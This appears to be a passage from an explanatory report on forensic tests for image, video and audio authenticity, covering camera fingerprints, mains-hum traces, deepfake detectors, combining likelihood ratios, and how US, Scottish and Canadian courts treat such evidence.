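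On images from the known generator, the reconstruction test had an AUC of 0.98 and the fringing test 0.82. On images from Midjourney and Sora, the reconstruction test's accuracy fell to 52.4%, while the fringing test detected 79.2%. This would be expected if physical traces depend less on the generator, but the evidence is weak. The researchers give no false-positive rate with the 79.2%, and they don't explain how they knew which generator had made images collected from social media. Colour fringing also cannot identify an individual sensor.

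Wyton and Rehman's system, which combines mains traces with checks of a video's content, starts with the checks that need little computation and runs the heavier ones only if the result is unclear. This took 54% less time than running every check, with no loss of accuracy. But accuracy was only about 50%, so the experiment shows reduced computation with no gain in detection.

*A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) combines hand-built forensic features with a neural network. Researchers can measure the error rate of a combined score directly, without assuming that the separate tests fail independently.

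### When ratios can be multiplied

Two ratios can be multiplied if the tests address the same pair of explanations and, under each explanation, the result of one test does not change the probabilities for the other. For results *A* and *B*, this means

P(*A*, *B* | explanation) = P(*A* | explanation) × P(*B* | explanation)

A sensor's pattern and the grid's frequency have unrelated physical causes, so accidental errors in the two tests should be nearly independent. If a video has a likelihood ratio of 19 from the camera test and 540 from the hum test, together they multiply the odds by 19 × 540, or about 10,000, when the alternative is that another phone of the same model recorded it at a random other time. If the alternative is another phone at the claimed time, the hum contributes nothing, so the ratio is 19. If the alternative is one forger who supplied both traces, the ratio is about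 1.

Tests of different kinds can also fail together. The inpainting exchange by Nebioglu and colleagues restores the original background, which defeats most learned detectors and also brings back the sensor fingerprint.

Suppose both tests pass every genuine picture, and out of 100 edited pictures they catch 90 and miss the same 10, whose backgrounds were restored. A clean result from one test raises the odds that a picture is genuine tenfold, and a clean result from the other adds nothing because both tests miss the same fakes. Multiplying the two ratios would give a hundredfold increase, which would be correct only if the tests missed fakes independently. Heavy compression causes a similar dependence because it weakens both the fingerprint and the detectors' cues.

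Two learned detectors trained on similar data are even less independent. This matters in Scotland, where criminal law requires a second independent source for crucial facts. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) discusses that rule in connection with AI detectors. A second detector that relies on the same cue would add little corroboration, even if a different company made it.

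### How courts treat the evidence

Camera matching reached court in the Scottish case that Fridrich and Goljan assisted with. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* describes PRNU as the de facto standard for verifying which camera took an image, but says that patterns shared between phones raise significant concerns about using it this way.

In US federal courts, expert testimony about a fingerprint, a mains trace or a detector's score must meet Rule 702, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version released for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence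 901(b)(9)*.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, narrowed the draft rule to artificial intelligence and added a requirement of advance notice. Under this version, a party would ordinarily need an expert after all. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A learned detector clearly fits that definition, but a program that only calculates a PCE or compares hum with a log may not. Under the draft's note, courts would consider whether developers validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had access to it, which could be a problem for commercial detectors.

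The committee did not send the new text out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

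A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), concerns suspected deepfakes. Someone challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, which means odds better than 1 to 1. If the other evidence left the odds of authenticity at 1 to 10, a test result would need a likelihood ratio above 10 to meet the standard.

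*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, suggested as support for a challenge, including odd metadata, unexplained edits and a missing original file. A break in the mains hum could count as an unexplained edit. A missing sensor fingerprint is not on the list and would rarely be enough by itself.

The committee decided in May that the change was not yet necessary, but it is keeping the draft ready. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 responding judges reported a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment that the government later had dismissed. Nobody has established that AI made the recording, and the public record contains no sign that a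 forensic test exposed it.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's non-binding guidance, which warns judges about both fabricated evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is fabricated. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

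### What an examiner should report

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends likelihood ratios for voice comparison, and its guideline also lets examiners express the strength of support in words. Malinka and colleagues advise examiners to use a deepfake detector's score only if the detector has been validated and calibrated for conditions like those of the case. Otherwise the examiner should report the recording's origin as inconclusive, even if the voice matches.

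Loison and colleagues say their new score is not ready for casework. They want examiners to set its threshold with pictures from the same phone model and software version, preferably from phones other than those used to test it. If the error rates stayed the same in that test, an examiner could report that a match is about 19 times more probable if the phone handed over took the picture than if another phone of the same model and software did. The report should add that this figure does not account for a copied fingerprint or a photographed screen.
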